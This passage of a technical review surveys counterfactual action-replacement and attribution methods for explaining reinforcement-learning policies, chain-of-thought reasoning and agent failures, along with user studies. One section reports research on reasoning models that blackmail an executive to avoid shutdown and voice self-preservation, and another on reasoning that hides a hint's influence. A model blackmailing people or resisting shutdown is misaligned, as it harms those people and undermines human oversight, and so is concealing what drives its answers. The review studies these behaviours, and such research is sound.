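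Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but cannot be relied on to explain it. Their experiments support this for two games and one type of network, although the three tests do not count equally against saliency maps. In Amidar, the map correctly suggested that the score affected the agent, but it could not show how or how much. In Breakout, the assumption that saliency should stay the same wherever the gap is is questionable, because a network might send the ball toward gaps everywhere and still be more sensitive to the pixels around some of them. A more direct test would move the gap and record where the agent sends the ball.

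That would show whether the agent responds to the gap. Action replacement can test whether aiming at the gap is worthwhile, by forcing the paddle to send the ball elsewhere, letting the agent play on, and comparing the scores. Counterfactual states, which are made by changing the situation until the policy acts differently, could help answer the first question but not the second.

### Dividing a replacement effect between features

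A hybrid method can start from the effect of a replacement and ask which features account for it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a set S of features as

v(S) = Q_S(s,a*) − Q_S(s,a),

where a* is the best action, a is the alternative, and Q_S is an action value learned with only the features in S. With no features, v is set to zero. The Shapley values then add up to the full gap between the two actions, which is the local effect of the replacement if the policy always chooses a*. A second version averages the gap over all the actions, and both have variants that compare the values of the next states instead.

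In one test, an agent crosses a small grid towards a goal on the right, with a reward of −2 for each move. A state's value depends only on its column. From the top left corner, moving up (into the wall) or down instead of right wastes one move, which lowers the total reward by 2. The method divides this loss between the row and the column. For moving up, it gives 0 to the row and 2 to the column, as one would expect, but for moving down it gives −1.1 to the row and 3.1 to the column. The row's score comes from values learned with the row as the only input, which differ between rows even though the true values do not. Shi and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that two actions with equal values can still differ in usefulness.

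Beechey and colleagues object more generally to retraining an agent with fewer features, because training may not converge when the agent cannot tell important states apart. Even if it does, the result describes an agent that learned to manage without the missing information, and that agent may behave quite differently from the original. Shi and colleagues also restrict their method to policies that have fully learned the task, so it would not suit the platelet or bridge policies, which are far from optimal.

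Some of the published scores are hard to interpret. In a game where a taxi delivers a passenger, the four feature scores for the best action compared with one alternative are −3.9, −1.9, −0.3 and 0.2. They add up to −5.9, but the best action cannot have a lower action value than the alternative. Either the scores measure something other than the difference in action value, or the learned values are inaccurate. Anyone using the method should compare the total with a direct estimate of the replacement effect, which takes only a few rollouts in a game this small.

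The identity from the robot example gives a simpler way to combine the two approaches, without retraining. One hides a feature, records which actions the original policy would then take, and measures the effect of each of those replacements. This separates the feature's influence on the choice from the choice's influence on the outcome. In the corridor, it would show that the sign changes the speed half of the time and that each change has no effect on the outcome. A single combined score would be zero, which would not show that the sign affects the speed.

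### Choosing a method

The table assumes a policy with n features.

| Method | Question | What it needs | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | How sensitive is the network's output to a tiny change in a feature? | The network's weights | Very low | Ranking features by sensitivity to changes that never occur or never alter the action |
| Perturbation | Does blurring or covering part of the input change the output? | The policy's outputs | One query per region | Creating inputs unlike any the policy has met |
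| Permutation | Does the action change if the feature has a value from another state? | The policy's outputs and a sample of states | Several queries per state and feature | Combining values that cannot occur together |
| Removing a feature and measuring results | Do the results depend on this information? | A model or simulator | A new chain or set of rollouts per feature | Treating a fixed value such as zero as "unknown", or missing a feature that another one duplicates |
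| Shapley values for behaviour | How much does each feature contribute to the choice? | The policy's outputs and how often it visits each state | Up to 2ⁿ feature sets, or a sample | Giving credit to an unused feature that goes together with a used one |
| Shapley values for outcomes | How much does knowing each feature in this state improve the result? | The same, plus a model or simulator | Up to 2ⁿ policy evaluations, or a sample | Reading zero as proof that the decision does not matter |
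| Counterfactual Shapley values | Which features account for the gap between two actions? | Values learned separately for each feature set | Up to 2ⁿ training runs | Describing the newly trained agents instead of the original policy |
| Action replacement | What would follow from a different action? | A reference action, and a model or simulator | A new chain or set of rollouts per replacement | Reading a large effect as proof that the policy recognised what was at stake |

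## Replacing a reasoning step or tool call in a language model

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can be treated as a sequence of decisions. The state is the text so far, including the question. The action is the next sentence, or the next tool call if the model can search the web or run code. The outcome is the final answer, or whether the task succeeds. The model picks each word at random using probabilities it calculates, so it can continue the same text in many ways. If the desired outcome is a correct answer, the value of a text is the probability that a continuation sampled from the model reaches that answer.

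Adding a sentence to the text is deterministic, so in pure reasoning all the randomness comes from the policy. A tool call also returns a result and may change something outside the text, such as a file, in which case the state must include the file as well as the text.

The analogy is weak for alternatives, because a blood bank can choose from 31 order sizes but nobody can list every possible next sentence. There is therefore no obvious worst or second-best action to use as a reference. Many studies instead sample another sentence from the model at the same point. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines the importance of a step as its advantage over the model's average continuation. Under this definition, every step scores zero if a strong model would reach the right answer from any point in the text.

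Written reasoning may also differ from the computation behind the answer. The model may have effectively computed the answer before it writes the steps, or something missing from the text may influence the steps. Replacing a sentence shows how that sentence affects the answer, but not why the model wrote it.

### Resampling one sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each sentence in a chain of thought. For a sentence S, they cut the text off just before S and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same from just after S. Each set of continuations gives a distribution of final answers.

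Some rollouts in the first set begin with a sentence that means much the same as S, so we learn little from them about what happens without S. To filter these out, Bogdan and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that are close together if the meanings are similar. They kept only rollouts whose first sentence had a cosine similarity to S below 0.8. Because 0.8 was the median, about half of all resampled sentences count as different, whether or not they mean something different from S.

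They compared the two distributions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(x) is the probability of answer x without S and q(x) is its probability with S, then

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

Suppose the model answers "19" or "20" equally often without S, and S raises the share of "19" to 90 per cent. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be the same if S raised the share of "20" to 90 per cent, so the divergence measures the size of the effect but not whether S helped. It also depends on the order of p and q, and swapping them gives 0.37.

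The main experiment used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. Bogdan and colleagues analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences, so 100 rollouts per sentence comes to about 288,000 rollouts. The analysis left out sentences that came after more than 98 per cent of rollouts agreed on the answer.

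Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than those that recalled facts or did calculations. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern. An older test, which forces the model to answer immediately after each sentence, ranked calculations highest instead. The two results are compatible because a plan can make a later calculation almost inevitable, but a model forced to answer at once does so before it can carry out the plan.

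One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so five digits would seem to give 20, but the binary form of the first 6 starts with a zero, so the answer is 19. The model was heading for 20 until its thirteenth sentence, where it began to convert the number to decimal. The share of correct rollouts rose sharply at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the change, because it had not yet done the conversion.

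Bogdan and colleagues also tried two measures based on attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier text. Some attention heads concentrate on a few sentences, and those sentences tended to have larger effects on later ones, though the average Spearman (rank) correlation was only 0.22. For the second measure, they blocked attention to a sentence and measured the change in later ones. The results had a correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

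They consider these correlations substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlations are still too low for attention to replace resampling when ranking individual sentences. For instance, sentences where the model checks its own work received a lot of attention but had relatively little effect on the answer. Such methods are attractive because they need less computation than resampling. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) says resampling takes a lot of computation and instead fits a causal model to the effects of interventions on the text.

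### When the same idea comes back

Deleting a sentence has little effect if the model compensates by writing the same thing a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore cut the text wherever a similar sentence reappears and sample again from there, repeating this until the idea no longer reappears. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience. They then compare the outcomes of runs that contain the sentence with those of runs in which nothing similar appears from that point on.

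Macar and colleagues applied this method to a scenario in which an AI system reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience, at about one to four rounds. Keeping them out changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. For two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 is a shift of about four percentage points. Planning sentences had larger effects. When they resampled only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important.

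They suggest that the statements about survival are rationalisations and do not drive the blackmail, but they do not regard this as definitive. The text before the replaced sentence stays the same and may already contain a similar statement, and the emails also mention the shutdown. Either could make the replaced sentence redundant, so replacing it could have little effect even if concern about survival does drive the blackmail.

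Planning sentences score high partly because the measure selects runs by what happens later, rather than just replacing one sentence and letting the run continue. A run in which no later sentence resembles a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever effect the original sentence had.

Macar and colleagues also compared different sources of replacement text. They inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences themselves, copied some from other chains of thought, and sampled others from the model at the point of insertion, selecting them for their meaning. Handwritten and copied sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while sampled ones cut it by up to 100 per cent. The models seemed to ignore 25 per cent of the handwritten sentences but only 11 per cent of the sampled ones. In mathematics problems,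 they seemed to ignore 9 per cent of the handwritten sentences and 32 per cent of the sampled ones, so handwritten replacements are not always weaker.

### Influences that the text leaves out

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions for which the hint made the model give that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they selected a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first part of that chain of thought and sampled 100 continuations.

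The more of the text they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint biases many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, appeared 30 per cent less often with the hint. Replacing single sentences could easily miss this influence, and searching for a sentence about the professor would not reveal it.

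A sentence can also predict the answer almost perfectly without affecting it. When a model decided whether to interview job applicants, 99 per cent of the runs containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection. Writing that sentence had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already determined it.

Other studies also find that many steps have little effect of their own. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. This probability often settled in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened the text by up to 55 per cent with negligible loss of performance. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) concludes that only a small subset of steps influences the answer.

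*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from Claude Opus 4.6-R's reasoning on 486 medical questions, and the answer changed less than 2 per cent of the time. The reasoning could still be useful, because the remaining steps may be able to make up for the missing one. The paper, which covers 16 frontier models, therefore distinguishes "scaffolding", reasoning that improves accuracy even though no particular step is necessary, from "decoration", reasoning that does not improve accuracy.

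*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) gives an example of such redundancy. It replaced steps with corrupted versions, let the model continue, and scored each step by how often the answer then became wrong. Pruning the reasoning based on these scores raised the average score of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88. This test covered only ten questions.

### Which step made an agent fail

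A language-model agent may take hundreds of steps before it fails, and an engineer wants to know which step to fix. Researchers usually define the decisive error as the earliest step at which replacing the wrong action with a correct one would have led to success. Although this definition is about replacing actions, many methods look for the error by asking a language model to read the log.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the agent instead. The method keeps all the steps before a chosen one, samples a new action there, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times and compares the failure rate with the observed failure. Rerunning from an early step also gives the agent another chance at every later step, which complicates the comparison.

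Suppose a customer-service agent looks up an order, decides whether to give a refund, and then carries out the decision. The decision is wrong half the time, and the other two steps make no difference. In the observed run, the agent wrongly paid a refund.

| Step | Failures when rerun from here | Reduction from the observed failure | Increase from keeping this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 50% | 50 points | 0 points |
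| Deciding | 50% | 50 points | 50 points |
| Paying the refund | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |

Looking up the order seems as harmful as the decision, because rerunning the agent from the lookup also gives it a new chance to decide. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which a rerun still clearly lowers the failure rate, which here is the decision.

The last column gives the same answer by comparing reruns from neighbouring steps, as Bogdan and colleagues do with sentences. It also shows how much each step contributed, which matters if several went wrong. Suppose 10 per cent of reruns from the first step fail, 90 per cent of those from the second, and all of those from the third. With enough reruns, Shah's rule would attribute the failure to the second step, although the first raised the failure rate from 10 to 90 per cent and the second only from 90 to 100.

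In a test on an artificial three-step process, the method correctly identified the step where Shah had planted the cause of the failure. When a failure requires two mistakes, the method uses Shapley values to divide the blame, and in another artificial test they split it almost equally. The demonstrations used mock tools because an agent cannot repeatedly issue real refunds to test alternatives.

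### Asking a judge or running the change

Asking a model to read the log costs much less than rerunning the agent, but the model's judgement may be wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that this method can still be expensive with a powerful model and unreliable on long runs. Shah puts the best accuracy at about 14 per cent on Who&When, a set of failed runs in which people labelled the decisive step.

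Some of the errors come from the labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and found the label uncertain in 14. On the other 15, GPT-4o picked the labelled step 44 per cent of the time and GPT-5 53 per cent. Agents often make several attempts at a task within one run, each with its own mistake, so there may be no single decisive step. Numbering the steps and adding the annotators' instructions to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one part of Who&When from 6 to 24 per cent.

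DoVer treats the judge's answer as a hypothesis and tests it. A language model divides the log into attempts, suggests a faulty step in each, and rewrites the plan or instruction at that step. The agents then rerun from that step three times. These reruns succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time on the harder web tasks, 27.5 per cent on easier ones and 49 per cent on mathematics problems.

In the web tasks, between 29 and 67 per cent of the guesses remained inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the new instruction. In one case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for doing so.

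An agent may succeed on a second try without any change, so a successful rerun does not prove that the original step was wrong. DoVer counts a guess as confirmed if at least two of three reruns succeed. If unchanged reruns succeed 30 per cent of the time, a useless edit will pass this test in about 22 per cent of cases. Ma and colleagues compared their method with two forms of self-correction, which recovered none of the failed runs, but neither form reran the same step without the edit.

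*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) included such a comparison in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For each of 172 turns, Zhang ran 16 continuations from the original action and from each of four alternatives, then repeated the measurement with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations. The effects in the two sets had a Pearson correlation of 0.736, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.330. A few large effects among many small ones could produce this pattern. Only three effects in the second set were clearly different from zero, so the effects of most turns remained uncertain even with this many continuations.

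Zhang then tried to rescue 30 failed runs. At the turn where the model had been least confident, the best alternative from the first set succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than the original action in new continuations. Picking the best alternative at a random turn did 3.33 points worse, a difference that could be due to chance (interval −2.08 to 13.33). Rescuing a run by changing an action therefore doesn't show that the run went wrong at that action.

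Another approach creates failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, the dataset's creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the new run if it failed. The labels are more reliable than human guesses, but the inserted errors may differ from the ones agents normally make. If each error gets only one rerun, some of the failures may have happened by chance.

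### Finding a turn worth training

In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) look for decisive turns to teach an agent to use new tools. Their research agent had trained mainly on text and made little use of two of its three new image tools. A stronger "teacher" model reads a failed run and picks a turn where a different choice might have helped. It then proposes a new thought and action using only the text before that turn, so it cannot use information the agent did not yet have. The agent continues after the new action.

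In 100 failed text-search runs, the agent succeeded 4 per cent of the time when it continued from the original context and 9 per cent after a change proposed by a teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 100 failed visual-search runs, the change raised the success rate from 11 to 23 per cent. With GPT-5 as the teacher, the rates after the change were only 6 per cent in text search and 17 per cent in visual search. The five extra successes in text search with Gemini could easily be luck. The test also does not separate the effect of the choice of turn from that of the new action's quality, and a strong teacher might have helped almost as much at a randomly chosen turn. For training, Liu and colleagues keep an example only if the agent succeeds after the change and a separate judge confirms that the change was useful.

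A turn with mixed results is not always a good one to train, because the differences may come from later events. *Critical-State RL* tests for this by sampling several actions at the same point and then several continuations of each. If z is the reward, x the text so far, a the action, and Q(x,a) the average reward after that action, then

Var(z|x) = Var(Q(x,a)) + E[Var(z|x,a)].

The first term is the variation between actions, and the second is the variation that remains once the action is fixed. Suppose two actions are equally likely and succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the choice of action. If both succeed half the time, the total is still 0.25, but the choice contributes nothing.

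The main experiment used tasks where a user asks for something before the necessary tool is available. The method estimated that the choice of action mattered more in the reply after the tool appeared (variance 0.0267) than in the reply before it (0.0103). Training the later reply raised accuracy from 14 to 28.3 per cent, while training the earlier one lowered it to 9.5 per cent. In tasks where the user left out some information, the method selected the earlier reply. Training that reply raised accuracy less, from 43.5 to 47.3 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent for training the other reply. These results show where training helps, but the measure, like entropy, can miss a vital choice that the model already makes correctly.

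*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* estimates the value of a choice without running the alternatives. A language model reads what happened after a given state and writes advice for that state. The method adds this advice to the agent's prompt and compares each action's new probability with its old one. It treats the logarithm of the ratio of new to old as an estimate of the action's advantage, up to a scaling factor. For example, if advice to fetch a key raises the probability of moving left from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of moving right from 0.8 to 0.4, the logarithms are 1.1 for left and −0.7 for right.

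In a small game where an agent fetches a key and opens a door, the method needed about a hundredth as many samples as ordinary rollouts to estimate the true advantages. This reduction comes from the language model's prior knowledge of keys and doors, so it may be smaller in an unfamiliar task. The supporting theorem proves only that the changed probabilities match the advantages for some reward function, which need not be the actual task's reward.

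### What each method reruns

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a claim about why an agent failed needs evidence from a rerun or from a method checked against reruns. They point out that AgentLocate defines the decisive step by what a correction would do but only asks a judge to reason about the correction's effect. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest change to a step that turns failure into success. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, CausalFlow runs the later steps where it can and otherwise predicts them. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer as a small model trained on 2,500 labelled failures to predict the decisive step from the log.

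| Method | What chooses the step | What runs again | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges on Who&When | A model reading the log | Nothing | About 14% accuracy |
| AgenTracer | A model trained on labelled failures | Nothing at the time of prediction | Not comparable |
| Causal Agent Replay | Failure rates of reruns from each step | The chosen step and everything after it | Correct step in an artificial test |
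| DoVer | A model reading the log | Three runs from each edited message | 18 to 49% of reruns succeed |
| CausalFlow | Tests of changed steps | Later steps, where possible | Repairs on four benchmarks |
| ToolAnchor | A stronger model reading the log | The run after a new action | Success up from 4 to 9% and from 11 to 23% |
| Critical-State RL | Variation between actions | Several continuations of each action | Up to 14.3 points gained by training |
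| Retrospective in-context learning | Advice from a model that has read the run | No alternative actions | About 100 times fewer samples in a small game |

A rerun also has to start from the right state. If an agent deleted a file by mistake, removing that step from the log does not restore the file. The rerun would then test what the agent does when it doesn't know about the deletion, not what would have happened if the file had never been deleted.

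Even a saved copy of the environment may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed rule instead of a language model to choose the actions. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when 5 per cent of tool calls failed, and in 20 states when 20 per cent failed. Runs restored from the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved states had left out the current position in the random number sequence, and including it removed every difference.

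The final result was the same in all these runs, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences would affect a language-model agent. An average effect can be estimated with new random events, but explaining one particular failed run requires the original ones. Shah notes that externally hosted models can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so an average is often the best available answer for these models.

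## Whether people understand a policy better when shown the alternative

For the delivery robot on the ice, the effect of replacing slow driving with fast driving is 0.4. Turning that number into an explanation still requires choosing which moment to show, which other action to use for comparison, how far to follow the two paths, and whether to use video, numbers or words. Experiments with people suggest that these choices matter a lot, and that comparing the policy's action with another doesn't always help.

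### Why people ask "why this rather than that?"

Many why-questions contain an unspoken comparison. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why it struck India rather than other countries with the same drought. The government's failure to store enough food may explain that. Both are causes of the famine, and the comparison determines which one answers the question.

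A contrastive explanation says why one event happened rather than another. The event that happened is called the fact, and the other is called the foil. In action replacement, the foil is the reference action. The comparison makes the question easier to answer because the explanation can leave out causes common to both cases. It also shows what the person asking had expected.

Lipton suggests that the ideal experiment would compare the same case with and without the event. Nobody can observe both, so people use a similar case for the comparison. A simulator comes close to the ideal because it can start twice from the same state. But Lipton's questions are about which earlier cause made the difference to an event, while action replacement shows what happens after an action is changed.

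Viewers have to infer the policy's reason from the consequences they are shown. In an example from *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), a vehicle takes road A, and another route would have taken longer, so we conclude that it took road A to save time. This inference works if the policy selects actions for their results. It fails for a robot that drives slowly on every surface, because a video of the robot skidding on ice at a higher speed would wrongly suggest that it had slowed down because of the ice.

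### From a number to two visible paths

The person asking may have a whole route in mind. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, let a user ask why an agent goes up and then right instead of right as far as the wall and then up. Their method adds value to the actions in the question until the agent prefers them. The added value shrinks with the distance d from the present state, in proportion to

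e^(−(d/σ)²),

so the agent gradually goes back to its own policy. A larger σ keeps it on the user's route for longer. The method then simulates both policies and describes in words the consequences that occur on only one of the paths, such as falling into a trap.

In a pilot survey by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people compared sample explanations and tended to prefer those that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The survey did not test whether the explanations helped people understand the agent better. The researchers note that the best single action in their small grid was usually obvious, so there was little to explain about it.

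Amitai and colleagues call their method for the simulated highway COViz, short for "Counterfactual Outcome Visualization". In every state of a run, the program forces the policy's second-best action once, then goes back and continues with the policy's own choice. The user sees a video of both paths over seven steps. The real car is green, and a red rectangle showing the alternative path starts around it and moves away as the paths separate. The difference may not have time to appear in fewer steps, while later situations increasingly affect what the viewer sees if the video runs longer.

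Each agent drove 200 simulated runs, which is far too much to watch, so COViz selects four scenes. It ranks states by

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)|,

where s₁ and s₂ are the states at the end of the two paths and V is the agent's own estimate of value. This is only part of the replacement effect. It leaves out the rewards collected during the seven steps, and the absolute value hides which path ended better.

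Amitai and colleagues had also tried selecting states by a more obvious measure, the gap between action values in the starting state. In the states chosen this way, the agent tended to return to its original path straight after the forced action, so the two paths looked almost identical. The agent can therefore estimate a large difference between two actions even when the difference is barely visible on screen. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of one.

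A ranking of decisions may not be a good guide to which ones to show people. Pouget and colleagues, and Levin and Chockler, evaluated their rankings with computer experiments and left user studies to others, so their results do not show that people learn the most from watching the top-ranked decisions.

### Video, bars or both

Amitai and colleagues compared the videos with reward decomposition, which splits an action value into types of reward. On the highway, the agents earned rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, so

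Q(s,a) = Q_lanes(s,a) + Q_speed(s,a) + Q_right(s,a).

The agent's network learns each part separately. A bar chart shows how much each part contributes to the gain the agent predicts, and the video shows what the agent would do.

The three agents had different priorities. One, for example, received a reward of 8 for keeping right, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. Participants watched four scenes per agent, then judged which of two rewards had higher priority for that agent. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of display. In the second, 49 people saw all three kinds of explanation, each with a different agent. The scores are the average share of correct answers.

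| Display | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes without an explanation | 0.31 | Not tested |
| COViz video | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Video and bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, the combination did significantly better than either explanation alone, and video and bars did not differ significantly. The second study always showed the combination last, so practice could have helped there, but the first study did not have this problem and produced nearly the same scores.

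The cause of the gain is less clear. According to the paper's description, the combined version showed bars for both the chosen action and the alternative, while the bars-only version seems to have shown them only for the chosen action. If so, some of the improvement may come from the extra bars rather than the video. Testing a group that saw bars for both actions but no video would settle this.

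The scores for video or bars alone are also hard to judge. Both were below 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two answers. But Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random, which would make sense if participants had a third answer, such as "no preference".

Participants' opinions of the explanations predicted their scores poorly. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the video on its own first and 26 ranked the combination last, although participants did best with the combination. One called it "too confusing". In the first study, the group that got no explanation had the highest average satisfaction and the lowest score, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

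The choice of scenes also mattered in a further experiment, where Amitai and colleagues picked scenes at random from ordinary driving. All the explanations helped about equally when the scenes happened to be informative, but only the combination did better than chance when they were not.

### When the comparison does not help

A contrastive explanation is shorter only if the person already knows what it refers to. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this with whole policies for moving through a maze. Participants memorised a simple policy belonging to "Alice", then used a decision tree to predict what another agent would do. Every branch ended in an action in the complete version of the tree, while some branches ended in "same as Alice" in the contrastive version.

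The complete tree generally worked better when it was the same size as the contrastive tree or smaller, as measured by response time or by how difficult people found the task. When the contrastive tree was smaller, the two did not differ significantly, apparently because recalling Alice's action took up whatever time the smaller tree saved. The participants were a selected group, since 36 of 87 people were excluded for failing the practice questions. The experiment tested descriptions of what a policy does, so it isn't direct evidence against showing the consequences of another action. It does show that people have no general preference for contrasts.

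*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) reports mixed results with agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and so can list their actual reasons. When asked why it fetched its own staff card to get coffee, such an agent gives six reasons, including that Ann was not in her office. When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives only two: its own card was available, and it prefers to use that one.

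The analysis covered 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone with full, contrastive or no explanations. People given contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those given full ones. Their median trust scores, out of 5, were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Ratings of the explanations' quality did not differ.

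These are measures of trust and opinion, and Winikoff did not test whether people could predict what the agents would do. One scenario suggests why a comparison can fail. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the explanation compared this with tossing it in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Someone who had expected the robot to wait would want to know that. Participants preferred the full explanation in this scenario.

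The second-best action, which COViz uses, has the same weakness, because it is the policy's next choice and may not be what the viewer expected. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) used a separate model to predict what a person would choose. In its experiment, 628 people made decisions about exercise recommendations, most of them with AI advice. People learned significantly more about the task when the explanation compared the AI's choice with the predicted human choice than when it only listed reasons for the AI's choice. They learned less when the comparison used a random alternative instead of the predicted choice, but this difference was only marginally significant.

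Asking people for their own choice first led to about as much learning as predicting that choice, but the people who were asked felt less competent and less in control. The experiment covered single decisions, and participants learned to do the task, not to understand a policy. Still, it supports getting the reference action by asking the user or predicting the user's choice, instead of taking it from the policy's own ranking.

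### The comparison with saliency maps

Amitai and colleagues left saliency maps out of their experiments because earlier work had found them less helpful than other explanations. They also cite a study using a simple strategy game, in which neither saliency maps nor reward bars alone significantly improved people's understanding, but the two together did.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared saliency maps with explanations that look ahead in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. For each explanation, 100 people had to say which goal the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

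| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent's play from a similar situation in training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen that influence the network for a given goal differ from those people consider important. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards.

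The result favours showing what happens later, but the videos did not include an alternative action. They may have worked because people could watch the agent play, and no comparison group saw an ordinary clip. The task also put saliency maps at a disadvantage, since they show what affects the next action and participants had to identify a long-term goal. Neither this study nor the highway experiments tested saliency maps and pairs of alternative paths on the same task.

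Confidence was misleading here as well. Among people who read a description of the next action, those who were very confident were right only 20.8 per cent of the time. For the videos, accuracy mostly rose with confidence, but two in five of the very confident answers were still wrong.

Counterfactual states can help too. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), the user names the action they expected, and a model generates an earlier state from which the agent would have taken it. People who saw these states were significantly better at identifying what in the environment made the agent fail. The states are closer to Lipton's question because they show a prior difference between fact and foil.

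### Explanations in words

A language model can describe a decision in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions, but its explanations can be plausible and false. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) measured how often such models get the underlying facts right by grading their answers against exact values from the model checker Storm. The seven environments included Frozen Lake, stock trading, dam control and the river-crossing puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.

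The questions come in ten types:

- **About one state:** how likely is success from here, and must every successful run pass through this state (a bottleneck)?
- **About the actions in a state:** which is best, which is worst, and how do they all rank?
- **About a group of states:** does it contain a bottleneck, or a dead end from which success is impossible?
- **About two states:** which is more promising, which is safer, and which is the bottleneck?

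For each type, the method selects up to 20 cases that should be difficult, such as two states with nearly the same probability of success.

Gross and Spieker report that Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step, passed 85 per cent of the cases. Gemma 4 31B passed 70 per cent and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B passed 43 per cent, while random answers passed 51 per cent. Finding dead ends and naming the worst action were among the hardest tasks. This is a drawback for explaining replacements, because those explanations often depend on how bad the other action would have been.

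The "85 per cent" is probably an average score rather than the share of fully correct answers. Under the paper's stated rule, a probability counts as correct only if it equals Storm's result, yet random answers score between 0.45 and 0.75 on these questions, which would be almost impossible without partial credit.

The result for the smallest model is also fragile. In four environments, every score for "more promising" and "safer" is either 0 or 1, which suggests there were very few pairs to test, perhaps only one. Without those eight scores, the smallest model averages about 0.50 and random answers about 0.47, so the model is no longer below the baseline. The two larger models remain well ahead, at about 0.83 and 0.72.

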